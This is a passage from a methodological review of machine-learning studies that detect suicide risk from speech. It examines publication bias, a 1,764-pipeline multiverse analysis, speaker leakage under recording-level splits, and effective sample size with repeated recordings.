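| Min and colleagues | 104 | High-risk and other patients | 10-fold | 69% |
| Belouali and colleagues | 124 | Veterans with and without suicidal thoughts | Nested 5-fold | AUC 0.78 |
| Stasak and colleagues | 246 | People with recent suicidal thoughts or an attempt, and others | 5-fold | 54% to 69% |
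| Iyer and colleagues | 281 | Helpline callers at imminent and low risk | Leave-one-out | 99.85% of speech frames |
| Pestian and colleagues | 379 | Suicidal people and others | Leave-one-out | AUC 0.76 |
| *Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* | 1,179 | Adolescents at risk and not at risk | Held-out tenth | 80.7%, with words |

Accuracy does not fall consistently as sample size grows in these studies. It is around 80% in the three smallest studies, about 70% in the middle of the table, and at best 69% in the study with 246 participants. But the helpline study does not fit this decline, and accuracy in the largest study is 81%.

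The studies that report an AUC suggest the opposite, with larger samples giving better results. Marie and colleagues found seven of them. The three smallest, with 68 to 104 participants, had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.67 from sound, and the four largest, with 120 to 379, had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.985. The two highest values come from one team's work with helpline callers, and seven studies are too few to settle the question. Still, the trend is unreliable because its direction depends on the measure used.

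Differences in the task can easily hide an effect of sample size or be mistaken for one. Ozdas and colleagues classified 85% of the men correctly when they compared high-risk men with healthy men, but only 75% when they compared them with depressed men. The high-risk men's voices, the equipment and the methods were the same, so changing the comparison group alone lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, about as much as the decline from the top of the table to the middle. The ten teams also assigned their labels in different ways.

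The studies also report different measures. Of the 29 classifier studies, 23 report accuracy, and most datasets had more people in the comparison group than in the at-risk group. Accuracy in such a sample depends partly on the group sizes, because a rule that labels everyone not at risk would be right more than half the time. Few studies give the sensitivity and specificity a reader would need to correct for this. Chance alone could also move the result of each of the smallest studies by 15 points or more.

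### What dementia research adds

Many dementia studies have tested whether speech can distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive impairment from healthy people. Because these studies address nearly the same question, it is easier to look for a trend across them. In *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022) found that studies with larger samples reported lower accuracy.

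A larger sample should help a model, so something else seems to raise the accuracy reported in smaller studies. The cause might be data leakage, researchers picking the best of many widely varying results, or journals accepting small studies only when their figures are impressive.

The conditions for such a trend also exist outside dementia research. *AI-driven speech biomarkers for disease diagnosis and monitoring* (2025) reviewed 96 studies of various diseases, and 50 of the studies had fewer than 100 participants. Most were at high risk of bias both in how researchers chose patients and how they carried out the speech test.

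### Separating overfitting from publication bias

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, fit a model to published results to estimate how real accuracy improves as the training sample grows. The model starts with a formula for this relationship, called a learning curve, and adds two distortions. Overfitting raises the accuracy a team observes, and publication bias determines which of the observed accuracies get published.

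An invented example shows why a correction is needed. Learning curves often follow a formula such as

accuracy = a − b/nᶜ

where n is the number of people, a is the best accuracy the method could ever reach, and b and c describe how far small samples fall short of it and how fast the gap closes. Let a and b both be 80 percentage points and c be one half. The true accuracy is then 64% with 25 people, 72% with 100 and 76% with 400. Suppose that every team tests its model properly and that each prediction is right or wrong independently of the others, but that journals accept only results of 75% or more.

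| People per study | True accuracy | Share of studies published | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% | 15% | 79% |
| 100 | 72% | 29% | 77% |
| 400 | 76% | 70% | 77% |

True accuracy rises by 12 points from the top row to the bottom, while published accuracy falls by about 2 points. The typical model trained on 25 people is right less than two-thirds of the time, but a reader who saw only the last column would conclude that 25 people are enough.

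Overfitting can produce a similar decline even when journals publish every study. If leakage adds 100/√n percentage points to the reported accuracy of each study with n people, the reported averages become 84% with 25 people, 82% with 100 and 81% with 400.

Selective publication and leakage affect the spread of results differently. If journals reject every result below 75%, the published small studies cluster just above 75% and none fall below it. If there is leakage but no rejection, the whole distribution shifts up but keeps its lower tail, so about 9% of studies with 25 people would still report less than 75%. Researchers can therefore, in principle, estimate the two effects separately from published figures, but they need many studies to do so because the difference is in the shape of the distribution and not just its average.

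Saidi and colleagues applied their method to collections of published models for recognising neurological conditions and estimated the limit of accuracy in each, which corresponds to *a* in the formula. These estimates depend on the method's assumptions. Real journals have no fixed cut-off, and some studies have more leakage than others. If small studies also had patients who were easier to classify, a model with no term for that would count the effect as overfitting or publication bias. The method would be poorly suited to suicide research, which has only 29 classifier studies, several of them sharing recordings, and no common task.

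The suicide literature contains one hint of publication bias. Iyer and Meyer searched for unpublished work and included three theses in their review. Doctoral students generally have to write up even disappointing results, whereas research teams can drop them. The lowest accuracies in the review are 21.4% for quadratic discriminant analysis and 30.1% for linear discriminant analysis, a simpler related method. Two of the three theses used both methods, but the review does not link the two figures to particular studies, so this is suggestive at most. Accuracies as low as 21% rarely appear in journals, and a median taken only from journals would be higher without them.

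### Easier cases and cleaner recordings

Small studies might also report higher accuracies because their task is easier, in which case the figures would be correct for that task. A team that recruits 30 people can interview each one carefully and record everyone in a quiet room, while a team that needs 1,000 may have to accept brief questionnaires, background noise and many borderline cases.

The recording conditions Iyer and Meyer describe fit this explanation. In most of the studies they reviewed, participants sat in a quiet room, and many read a set text or held a vowel. Only one study, with three participants, used telephone recordings. Marie and colleagues report that reading aloud tends to give better results than spontaneous speech. Some studies also compared very different groups. One at Cincinnati Children's Hospital compared 30 adolescents who had come to the emergency department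 with suicidal thoughts or behaviour to 30 who had come with orthopaedic injuries.

The helpline studies do not fit the pattern of smaller samples reporting higher accuracy. Iyer and colleagues had more participants than most teams, yet they report the highest accuracy of all. They left out callers at moderate risk, which might explain the result by making the groups easier to tell apart. Clean sound cannot explain it, because they used recordings of real telephone calls.

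Comparing only clear-cut groups can raise accuracy without any overfitting, leakage or luck. Suppose a voice score has a correlation of 0.4 with the severity of suicide risk, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and both follow a bell curve. If a team divides everyone into a higher-risk and a lower-risk half, the score puts 63% of people in the right half. If the team instead compares only the tenth of people at highest risk with the tenth at lowest risk, the same score is right 77% of the time, an increase of 14 percentage points.

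An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing the sample size while keeping the recordings and cases fixed. Flint and colleagues came close to this in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (2021), the brain-scan study with 48 pipelines that Berisha and colleagues cite. The best accuracy was 79% on test sets of 100 people and 95% on test sets of 20. The test sets were drawn at random, so small tests can produce very high figures even without systematically easier patients. Easier cases may still add to the effect in real studies, and in suicide research they probably do.

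A larger sample will lower a high accuracy figure that is due to chance, but not one that is due to clear-cut groups if the additional people are recruited by the same rule. In the example above, a study of 10,000 people from the two extreme tenths would still report 77%, while the same score would be right for 63% of the people in an unselected sample.

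## One dataset analysed in 1,764 ways

The studies compared in the previous section differ in their participants, tasks and methods, so comparing them cannot show how much of a reported accuracy comes from the analysis. A multiverse analysis can show this for a single dataset. Researchers list the reasonable options at each step of the analysis, run every combination on the same data, and report all the results. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three ways to measure something, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two ways to fit them. That makes 36 analyses of one question, and a conventional paper would report only one of them.

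In *Multiverse analysis of machine learning*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,764 pipelines to detect suicidal thoughts in speech from 96 students at one Chinese university. They are almost certainly the same 96 students as in the team's smartphone paper (Lyu and colleagues), because the two papers give identical recruitment figures, ages and numbers of men and women.

### The four choices

As in the smartphone paper, the dataset covered 48 students with suicidal thoughts and 48 without, with 16 sentences per student and 570 acoustic features. Four sentences were positive, four negative, four neutral and four related to suicide. The team tested every pipeline by five-fold cross-validation, split by participant and repeated five times with different folds. All pipelines used the same folds, so none had an easier test. The team scaled the data, selected features and trained the models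 using only the training folds, which rules out the inflated scores that come from choosing features on the whole dataset.

The pipelines differed in four choices, which had 2, 6, 21 and 7 options, for a total of 1,764 combinations. The last column below gives the average AUC of the worst and best option for each choice.

| Choice | Options | Average AUC by option |
|---|---|---|
| How to scale the features | 2 | 0.723 to 0.731 |
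| How to select features | 6 | 0.719 to 0.733 |
| How many features to keep | 21 (from 10 to 30) | 0.717 to 0.741 |
| Type of model | 7 | 0.631 to 0.789 |

The AUCs of individual pipelines ranged from 0.508, barely better than chance, to 0.856. The team had set two conditions for calling the models robust. The models met the one for effectiveness, with an average AUC of 0.727 against a minimum of 0.70, but failed the one for stability, because the standard deviation was 0.065 and the limit was 0.0485.

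Only the type of model made much difference on average. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the type of model accounts for about 56% of the variance in AUC, and the other three choices together account for about 2%. The rest comes from particular combinations of choices. For instance, the support vector machine depended heavily on how the team scaled the features, while scaling hardly affected the models built from decision trees. In *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a multiverse analysis from computational social science, the choice of algorithm also mattered more than the other decisions.

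| Type of model (252 pipelines each) | Lowest AUC | Median AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.692 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| XGBoost | 0.618 | 0.779 | 0.856 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.629 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| Support vector machine | 0.619 | 0.746 | 0.818 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.566 | 0.717 | 0.783 |
| Logistic regression | 0.546 | 0.698 | 0.800 |
| Neural network | 0.508 | 0.634 | 0.775 |

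The random forest trains 300 decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions, so a few unusual students have limited influence. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Neural networks usually need far more data than the about 77 students available for training in each round.

The team left most model settings at the software's defaults. This avoids tuning the models to the data, but few researchers would consider a default neural network as good a choice as a random forest for a dataset of 96 people. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* against treating options as interchangeable when they may not be. The AUC would still vary without the neural networks, with an average of 0.74 and a low of 0.546.

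The 1,764 pipelines don't cover every choice researchers can make. All of them used the same noise removal, 570 starting features and definition of suicidal thoughts. In *Multidimensional Signals and Analytic Flexibility*, 46 teams given the same speech dataset and question reported substantially different effect sizes.

The AUCs of the weakest pipelines may also be too high. The lowest accuracy was 33%. With two groups of equal size, a model that is wrong two-thirds of the time is probably ranking people in reverse, which should give an AUC well below 0.5, but no pipeline had an AUC that low. Some statistical software automatically reverses the ranking in such cases, which could explain the mismatch.

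### What a reader of one pipeline would have believed

If the team had published only its best pipeline, an XGBoost model with 23 features, readers might have seen a promising screening tool. Its AUC of 0.86 is higher than the roughly 0.80 that Belouali and colleagues obtained from veterans using both the sound and the words of their speech. If the team had published only its worst pipeline, a neural network with 18 features and an AUC of 0.51, readers would have concluded that reading aloud reveals nothing about suicidal thoughts. The median pipeline had an AUC of 0.74, a moderate result that might justify a larger study.

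All three papers could have truthfully described the same students, a participant-level split and no leakage, so readers could not have told which one had the unusual result. The review by Marie and colleagues includes 16 classifier studies that tested only one type of model, and readers have much the same problem with those.

The smartphone paper, published three months after the multiverse analysis, is a real example. It highlights an AUC of 0.813 from a random forest with 16 features. The highest AUC among the 84 multiverse pipelines with 16 features is also 0.813, so this may well be the same pipeline. The result is only 0.02 above the median for random forests, and the team states that it fixed the feature selection method in advance. But the smartphone paper does not cite the multiverse analysis, *Robust Acoustic Markers of Suicidal Ideation in College Students* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues,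 2026), which the team had posted as a preprint in January, so its readers see only seven results and not the wider range.

### The same 96 people every time

Every pipeline used the same students, so the spread between pipelines does not include the variation from recruiting different students. With groups of 48, that variation gives an AUC a standard error of about 0.05. If the two sources of variation are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.065² + 0.05²), or about 0.08. A team that recruited another 96 students in the same way and picked one of these pipelines at random could get an AUC anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.89. This range is rough because some pipelines probably did well by happening to suit these students.

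In the smartphone paper, the random forest has a 95% interval of 0.77 to 0.84, much narrower than the 0.73 to 0.90 that the standard formula gives for two groups of 48. The published interval may reflect only how much the results varied between folds.

Recruiting more people would reduce the uncertainty that comes from who happened to take part, but it might not make the pipelines agree. Klau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty*, simulated health data to study how conditions such as diabetes relate to mortality. In their smallest samples, the estimates depended more on who was in the sample than on which other variables the model included. With 200,000 people, sampling had almost no effect, but the choice of variables still made a noticeable difference. Prediction models can behave similarly.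 Burkhardt and Gießing (2026), in *The Comet Toolbox*, used 192 pipelines to recognise autism from the brain scans of 871 people, and accuracy still ranged from near chance to about 70%.

The average AUC of 0.727 is more informative than the best one because the team did not select it for being high. The average still depends on who happened to be recruited, but chance is unlikely to explain a figure this far above 0.5. If the recordings contained no information about the groups, the standard error would be about 0.06, which puts the average almost four standard errors above 0.5. Cross-validated results vary somewhat more than this calculation assumes, though probably not enough to change the conclusion. Splitting the data by participant also prevented the models from succeeding by recognising individual voices. The recordings of the two groups therefore very probably differed in some way.

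### Whether the features are stable

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the acoustic features behind the models' unstable performance are themselves stable. They ranked the features by how important they were to the models, how often the pipelines selected them, and how well the pipelines that used them performed. Six of the top ten describe pitch, mostly how much it varies, and the other four describe the spread of energy over frequencies. They then tested each of these ten for an association with suicidal thoughts in 24 ways, combining three kinds of scaling, four sets of adjustments for age and sex, and two types of regression. Of the 240 tests, 237 were statistically significant, and the direction of each feature's association never changed.

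Only 80 of the 240 tests were different. Rescaling a feature, like converting a height from centimetres to inches, cannot change a standardised effect or its statistical significance, so each result appears three times and 237 out of 240 amounts to 79 out of 80. The eight remaining tests of each feature are also very similar, since they use the same students and differ only in the adjustments and the type of regression.

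More seriously, the check is partly circular. The team chose these ten features because they helped to separate the 96 students, then tested whether they separated the same 96 students. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of error circular analysis, or "double dipping". Selecting features inside the training folds keeps this error out of the AUCs but not out of the later tests of the ten features, because every student is in the training data for four of the five folds.

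If none of the 570 features were related to suicidal thoughts, about 28 would still differ significantly by chance, as in the invented study. The pipelines would keep selecting the strongest of these, and the ten selected most often would differ significantly in nearly all of the 240 tests, always in the same direction. The team could therefore have found a count close to 237 with no real signal.

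*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that using data twice is not always a mistake. It quotes a definition by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, under which reuse is a problem when the test result is not independent of the reason for the selection. Here the result and the reason are closely linked, because the features that differ most between the groups are also the most likely to be useful to a model.

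Selection is unlikely to explain the result for the strongest pitch feature. According to the test statistics in the smartphone paper, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100,000. The chance of finding even one that strong among 570 independent random features is about 4%. The evidence for the weaker features is less convincing, and testing them properly would require students whose data were not used to choose them. Lyu and colleagues also analysed men and women separately and found differences in the same directions, but these were the same students. The median effect was 0.46 in the men and 0.22 in the women.

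A feature can also show a consistent pattern across analyses of one group and a different pattern in another. The students with suicidal thoughts varied their pitch more than the comparison group. *A Machine Learning-Based Case–Control Study on Suicide Risk Identification* describes earlier research as finding less pitch variation in people with suicidal tendencies, and Belouali and colleagues found that suicidal veterans sounded flatter and less animated. Differences in language or speaking task might explain the contrast, but the 1,764 analyses cannot show whether they do, because they all used the same recordings.

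### What the difference between the groups might be

The students with suicidal thoughts averaged 19.25 years old, about a year older than the comparison group's 18.27. The team had drawn the comparison students at random, although they are called "matched controls" in the paper's abstract. If ages in each group follow a bell curve, ranking the students by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.69, not far below the pipelines' average of 0.727.

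Age probably explains much less of the result than this suggests. The models did not have the students' ages, and a voice changes little between 18 and 19. In the tests of the ten features, the average effect was 0.35 unadjusted and 0.36 after adjusting for age. However, the team did not adjust the 1,764 prediction models for age, so age may still have influenced the AUCs.

Depression is harder to rule out because the team did not measure it separately. The screening questionnaire has sections on despair, sleep and optimism, so the students who screened positive were probably more distressed in general, and depression can also change the voice. Lyu and colleagues wrote about vocal biomarkers and clinically deployable screening tools in the preprint, but in the published version they say the acoustic differences probably reflect a combination of suicidal thoughts, depression, anxiety and general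 distress.

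## What happens when one person's recordings fall on both sides of the split

All 1,764 pipelines in the previous section used a participant-level split. Some researchers instead use a recording-level split, which puts most speakers on both sides of the split. A model can then reach high accuracy even if it has learned nothing about suicide risk.

### Why recognising the speaker is enough

People sound different in recordings because of their anatomy, accent and speech habits, and often because they used different microphones. These traits stay the same across a participant's recordings, and in most studies the label does too. A model trained on some of those recordings can therefore label a new one correctly just by matching it to the old ones.

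Suppose the invented team with 60 participants replaces its real labels with a coin toss for each person, so the voices cannot contain any information about the labels. All ten of a person's recordings get the same label. For each test recording, the model finds the most similar training recording and copies its label.

With a recording-level split into five parts, each test recording has about seven others from the same person in the training data. Suppose the closest match comes from the same person 90% of the time. Those predictions are all correct. The other 10% match a stranger, whose label is right half the time, so the accuracy is 90% + 5%, or 95%. In general, if the model finds the right speaker for a share r of the recordings,

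accuracy = r + (1 − r)/2

Even a model that recognises the speaker only half the time would score 75%. If the data are split by participant, the model has no training recording of the same person to match, and its accuracy drops to 50%, as expected when labels are assigned by coin toss.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, did much the same with real voices. They took smartphone recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, at least 100 from each man, and shuffled the diagnoses among the 22 men. They split the recordings at random, trained a model, and repeated this 1,000 times with new shuffles. The AUCs centred on 0.95, although the labels were meaningless. The AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled results, so the model had learned little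 or nothing about Parkinson's disease.

The shuffled AUCs were lower with 42 men and lower again with 240, because it is harder for a model to tell more people apart. The men in the larger groups could also have contributed fewer recordings each. Speaker leakage is therefore likely to inflate accuracy figures most in small studies with many recordings per person.

### How much accuracy speaker overlap can add

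Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect of this overlap in depression research. They cut interviews with 189 people into 6,545 segments and set aside 714 segments from 38 of the people as a test. They trained one model on 5,117 segments from the other 151 people, and a second on the same number of segments, including 714 other segments from the 38 test speakers. When they used a large pretrained speech model adapted to the task, the first version classified 58.74% of the test segments correctly and the second classified 97.65% correctly.

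The model trained with overlap also correctly identified which of the 38 people was speaking 91% of the time, compared with less than 3% by guessing. Another family of models could barely distinguish the speakers, and overlap raised their accuracy by at most about 8 percentage points. One model scored 54.76% both with and without overlap, probably because it gave every segment the same answer. If so, the adapted model's 58.74% on speakers who weren't in its training data was only about 4 percentage points better than a constant answer.

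Speaker overlap can raise accuracy even when the same person's recordings have different labels. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) tested emotion recognition models, mostly on collections in which each actor performs every emotion. In those collections, a model can learn how a particular actor sounds when angry, even though the actor's identity alone does not reveal the emotion. Across 21 combinations of model and collection, accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points when the researchers kept the test speakers out of training.

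Some of that fall happens because holding people out leaves fewer voices for the model to learn from. The largest drops came from a collection with only four actors. But in a collection with 107 speakers, one model's score still fell from 80% to 50%.

### How common the problem is, and a dispute about the solution

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict a clinical outcome from several records per person. Of these, 28 split the data by record and 34 by participant. Among the 47 papers that gave a usable figure, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13% for those that split by participant. The papers dealt with different conditions, so the split may not explain the whole gap.

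To isolate the effect of the split, Saeb's team split the same data both by participant and by recording. The data came from 30 people who carried a phone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked and used stairs. When the team divided the participants into two parts, the error in recognising the activity was 27% with two people and 9% with all 30. When it split by recording, the error was about 2% however many people it included.

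The team also simulated patients and healthy people to test each model on ten new artificial people. Participant-level cross-validation came close to the error on these new people, while recording-level cross-validation gave an error that was much too low, with the widest gap when there were the fewest people.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents a debate about these results between two reviewers of the Saeb et al. paper and the team that wrote it. Max Little, one of the reviewers, argued that participant-level splits also have biases. Each person's measurements tend to cluster together, as Little showed with voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. Leaving a person out may therefore remove part of the pattern the model needs, so that it learns too little and its test error is too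 high. Results also vary widely when a team leaves out one person at a time.

Little also worried that readers might trust a result simply because the team used the recommended participant-level split. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can succeed by detecting age, even with that split. Little suggested splitting the data both by participant and by recording, where the data allow it, and treating an unexpected gap between the two results as a sign that the model may be recognising people.

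The point about age is correct, and it applies to any confounder. The point about learning too little describes a real problem, but the same problem arises in screening. A helpline would use a model on callers whose voices were not in its training data, and a model trained on 60 people will lack some of the patterns it needs for them. A participant-level split measures this weakness. The resulting figure may be lower than a larger study could achieve, but it is a fair estimate for the team's model.

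Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of underfitting in their participant-level tests, but underfitting can't explain the results with shuffled labels either. Shuffled labels contain no pattern for a model to miss, and the recording-level AUC was still 0.95.

### When the same person may appear on both sides

If a clinic wants to notice when the risk rises for a patient it already knows, the model may train on that patient's earlier recordings, because the clinic would have them. Saeb's team and Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer in the debate, agreed on this. Researchers should then split each person's recordings by date, training on the earlier ones and testing on the later ones. A random split would let the model use a patient's future recordings to judge past ones.

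Splitting recordings by date cannot by itself show that a model is useful, because many people's labels never change. Of the 124 veterans studied by Belouali and colleagues, 98 gave the same kind of answer about suicidal thoughts every time they took part. A rule that repeats each person's last answer would be right about all 98 without analysing any sound, but it would never detect a change. A monitoring model has to beat this rule, and the fairest test uses people whose answers change.

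It may be easier to recognise a speaker from their voice than to detect changes in their symptoms. In *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with the depression team above, analysed daily video diaries by people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks and who rated their symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder each day. Averages of pitch, loudness and word length distinguished the speakers very consistently. Yet over 5,311 days of recordings, a person's departures from their own average had almost no relation to that day's symptoms, with correlations no larger than 0.04. The study covered only four simple measurements and did not examine suicidal thoughts.

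In the test with speaker overlap in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, each participant gave only one interview, so their training and test segments came from the same conversation and had the same label. The paper describes this test as a case of repeated diagnosis, but the 97.65% result does not show that the model could follow a patient over time.

### A re-examination of 25 depression studies

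In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues checked the methods and, where available, the code of 25 studies from a systematic review of depression detection. They judged that 12 of the studies had data leakage or were at high risk of it, usually because the same speakers appeared in the training and test data. Twenty of the 25 used the same collection of 189 interviews, which was also used in the depression experiment above.

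The evidence for leakage is stronger in some of the 12 studies than in others. In one, the published code puts the same speakers on both sides of the split. In two others, Sha's team inferred leakage because the error curves for the training and validation data matched suspiciously well. In another, they thought 15-second pieces of the same recording had probably ended up in different sets.

In the figures that Sha's team lists, the median accuracy is 82% for the 12 studies and 83% for the 13 without evidence of leakage. However, five of the six studies with an accuracy of 90% or more are among the 12. Leakage may explain some of the highest accuracies, but the studies differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much it raised them.

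The team therefore ran its own experiment, using voice recordings of people from five specialist clinics in North America. It cut each recording in half. The model trained on first halves and classified each second half by comparing it with the five most similar first halves. In one condition, the training and test sets contained different people, and in the other, the same person could be in both.

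| | Different people | Same people on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 67% |
| Sensitivity | 42% | 60% |
| Specificity | 68% | 68% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55% | 64% |

(Sha's team reports Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It rose from 0.11 to 0.28, and the last row expresses the same change as balanced accuracy.)

Finding more of the depressed participants hardly changed plain accuracy, because they made up only about 13% of the sample. The increase is much smaller than the 39 points in the experiment by Yeh and colleagues. One reason is that each person had only one half-recording in the training data, so a recognised speaker could supply only one of the five votes. Studies that cut each recording into dozens of pieces give a model many more chances to match a voice.

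A second experiment varied the random seed, a number that determines the computer's seemingly random choices, such as who goes into the training data. Over 50 seeds, the accuracy of this kind of model ranged from 50% to 76%. A model that compares recordings in this way normally makes no random choices itself, so most of the range probably came from how the seed divided the people. A single seed can therefore produce a high accuracy by chance, but only one of the 25 studies had used more than one seed.

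When Sha's team kept each speaker's recordings on one side of the split and averaged over many seeds, none of its models detected depression reliably, with balanced accuracy between 50% and 54%. This is disappointing for a dataset with more than 700 people, but it does not rule out a weak signal. The participants read a set text, the team did not tune its models, and many participants had come to the clinics with voice or neurological disorders that could mask the effects of depression.

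### How four suicide studies divided their recordings

Readers of suicide studies often cannot tell which split a team used. Belouali and colleagues state theirs clearly in their study of veterans. *A Machine Learning-Based Case–Control Study on Suicide Risk Identification*, a study of psychiatric patients in Guangdong, does not make its split clear. Neither do two conference abstracts, *Examination of Speech Analysis to Predict Suicidal Behavior in Depression* (Yünden, Ak and colleagues, 2024) and *Application for monitoring the patients with suicidal tendencies* (Bratan, Tau and colleagues, 2026).

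| Study | People | Recordings | Unit of the split | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belouali and colleagues | 124 | 588 | Participant | AUC 0.78 from sound, 0.80 with words |
| *A Machine Learning-Based Case–Control Study* | 60 in the first phase | Nine answers each | Not stated | 77.82%, with words |
| Yünden and colleagues | 90, in three groups of 30 | One set text, read aloud | Not stated | 90% for suicidal patients or not, 68% for suicidal or depressed |
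| Bratan and colleagues | Groups of 49, 31 and 49 | Interviews, number not stated | No test data described | 81.6% |

Belouali's team split the recordings by participant to imitate the screening of new people. The paper gives a single list of the 15 best features, chosen from 679 measurements of sound and words, but does not say whether the team chose them inside the training folds. The team also tried several minimum lengths for a recording and found that 25 words worked best. If it made these choices using the test results, the AUC of 0.80 is somewhat too high, even with the split by participant.

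The Guangdong team used five-fold cross-validation but did not say what it divided into folds. The main text reports 98 patients, 60 in the first phase and 38 in the second, though the abstract says 90. One first-phase model's average accuracy of 77.82% matches four folds of 11 items, with 34 of the 44 correct, and one fold of 10, with 8 correct. The first phase's five other accuracies for models that used sound also fit these fold sizes, which add up to 54 items, fewer than the 60 participants. The team had excluded noisy recordings, which could explain the difference, so it probably scored one item per person. In that case, nobody could have been on both sides of the split.

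Feature selection is a greater concern in that study. The team compared the two risk groups on every feature and put the significant ones into the model, but does not report doing this separately within each training fold. If it selected features using data from all participants, the accuracy is likely to be inflated, as it was in the earlier simulations with pure noise.

The figures from Yünden and colleagues also suggest one prediction per person. For the comparison with 90% accuracy, they report a sensitivity of 93%, a specificity of 86% and a positive predictive value of 88%. With two groups of 30, this corresponds to 28 and 26 people classified correctly, or 54 out of 60. The 68% corresponds to 41 out of 60. Speaker leakage is therefore unlikely, unless the team combined predictions for shorter pieces of each reading.

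With only 60 people in each comparison, the results are still imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 80% to 95% for the 90% figure and 56% to 79% for the 68% figure. The 68% figure is more relevant to a psychiatric clinic, which needs to tell suicidal patients from other depressed patients.

Bratan and colleagues studied three groups: people who had just attempted suicide, people who had spent four weeks in hospital after an attempt, and people with depression and suicidal thoughts. Their abstract does not say whether the 31 people in the second group were also among the 49 in the first. It also describes no test set, so the 81.6% figure could come from new people, other recordings of the same people, or the training data.

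None of this shows that speaker leakage occurred in any of the four studies. In a separate study, Min and colleagues treated repeated recordings from the same patients as independent.

### The order of the steps

A participant-level split prevents speaker leakage only if the team makes it before anything else. A safe order, which extends nested cross-validation to every step of preparation, is as follows:

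1. Give each person one identity code, gather all of that person's recordings under it, and assign whole people to the folds. Each fold should have a similar share of at-risk people.
2. Set one fold aside. Calculate the averages and ranges for scaling the features from the training people only, then apply the same numbers to the test people.
3. Select the features using the training people only.
4. If at-risk recordings are rare, add extra copies or artificial examples to the training data only.
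5. Tune the model by splitting the training people again, also by person.
6. Test the finished model once on the fold that was set aside, then repeat everything from the second step for the next fold.

The fourth step matters because many teams have few at-risk recordings. Belouali and colleagues had one at-risk recording for every six others, and after the split they used SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples by blending similar real ones. If a team does this before the split, some artificial training examples will be partly made from test recordings. Baah-Mensah and Owusu found a similar error in several papers on emotion, where researchers made copies of each recording with altered pitch or speed before splitting the data, so the test sets contained altered copies of clips the models had trained on.

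Scaling is usually a smaller problem, but it can matter when a team adjusts each voice to that speaker's average. In one emotion study that Baah-Mensah and Owusu examined, accuracy was 75.7% with ordinary scaling and 84.3% when the researchers scaled each test speaker by that speaker's own recordings. The average was a good baseline because they had recordings of every test speaker in every emotion, which a helpline doesn't have for a first-time caller.

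A team can check for leakage by repeatedly shuffling the labels between people, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did, and rerunning the whole analysis each time. If the AUCs do not centre on 0.5, information is leaking. This simple form of the check works only when each person has a single label.

### How much repeated recordings are worth

Even with a correct split, 1,600 recordings from 100 people give a less precise result than recordings from 1,600 people. The standard correction comes from studies that sample people in groups, such as students in seminars. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group. For speech, each person is a group of m recordings. Dividing the total number of recordings from n people by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

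nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike two recordings of the same person are than recordings of different people. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike, and each recording counts in full. If ρ is 1, a person's recordings are identical, and the extra ones add nothing. For 100 people with 16 recordings each and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,600 / 8.5, or about 188.

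| ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% margin around an accuracy of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | ±2 points |
| 0.25 | 337 | ±4 points |
| 0.5 | 188 | ±6 points |
| 0.9 | 110 | ±7 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±8 points |

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, since acoustic features vary widely in stability. In *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, correlations between repeated tests ranged from −0.06 to 0.97, depending on the feature, the task and the number of recordings averaged. *Exploring Test-Retest Reliability and Longitudinal Stability of Digital Biomarkers for Parkinson Disease* found average correlations between 0.24 and 0.39 for even the most stable voice features in smartphone recordings.

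The margin of error around an accuracy figure depends on how correlated the model's errors are across recordings of the same person, which can differ from how correlated the features are. A model that misclassifies one recording of a person will often misclassify the others for the same reason. A team can estimate the error correlation, ρ, from its own test predictions if it recorded who was speaking in each one.

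Adding more recordings per person soon stops helping, because the effective sample size approaches n/ρ as m grows. With 100 people and ρ = 0.5, it can never exceed 200. At the same ρ, the 588 recordings from veterans would be equivalent to about 205 independent ones, or somewhat fewer because some veterans recorded more often than others. Sensitivity is estimated only from the 84 recordings labelled as suicidal, which came from 34 veterans, so each of the five test folds contained about seven of these veterans.

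## What studies from one or two sites may measure besides suicide risk

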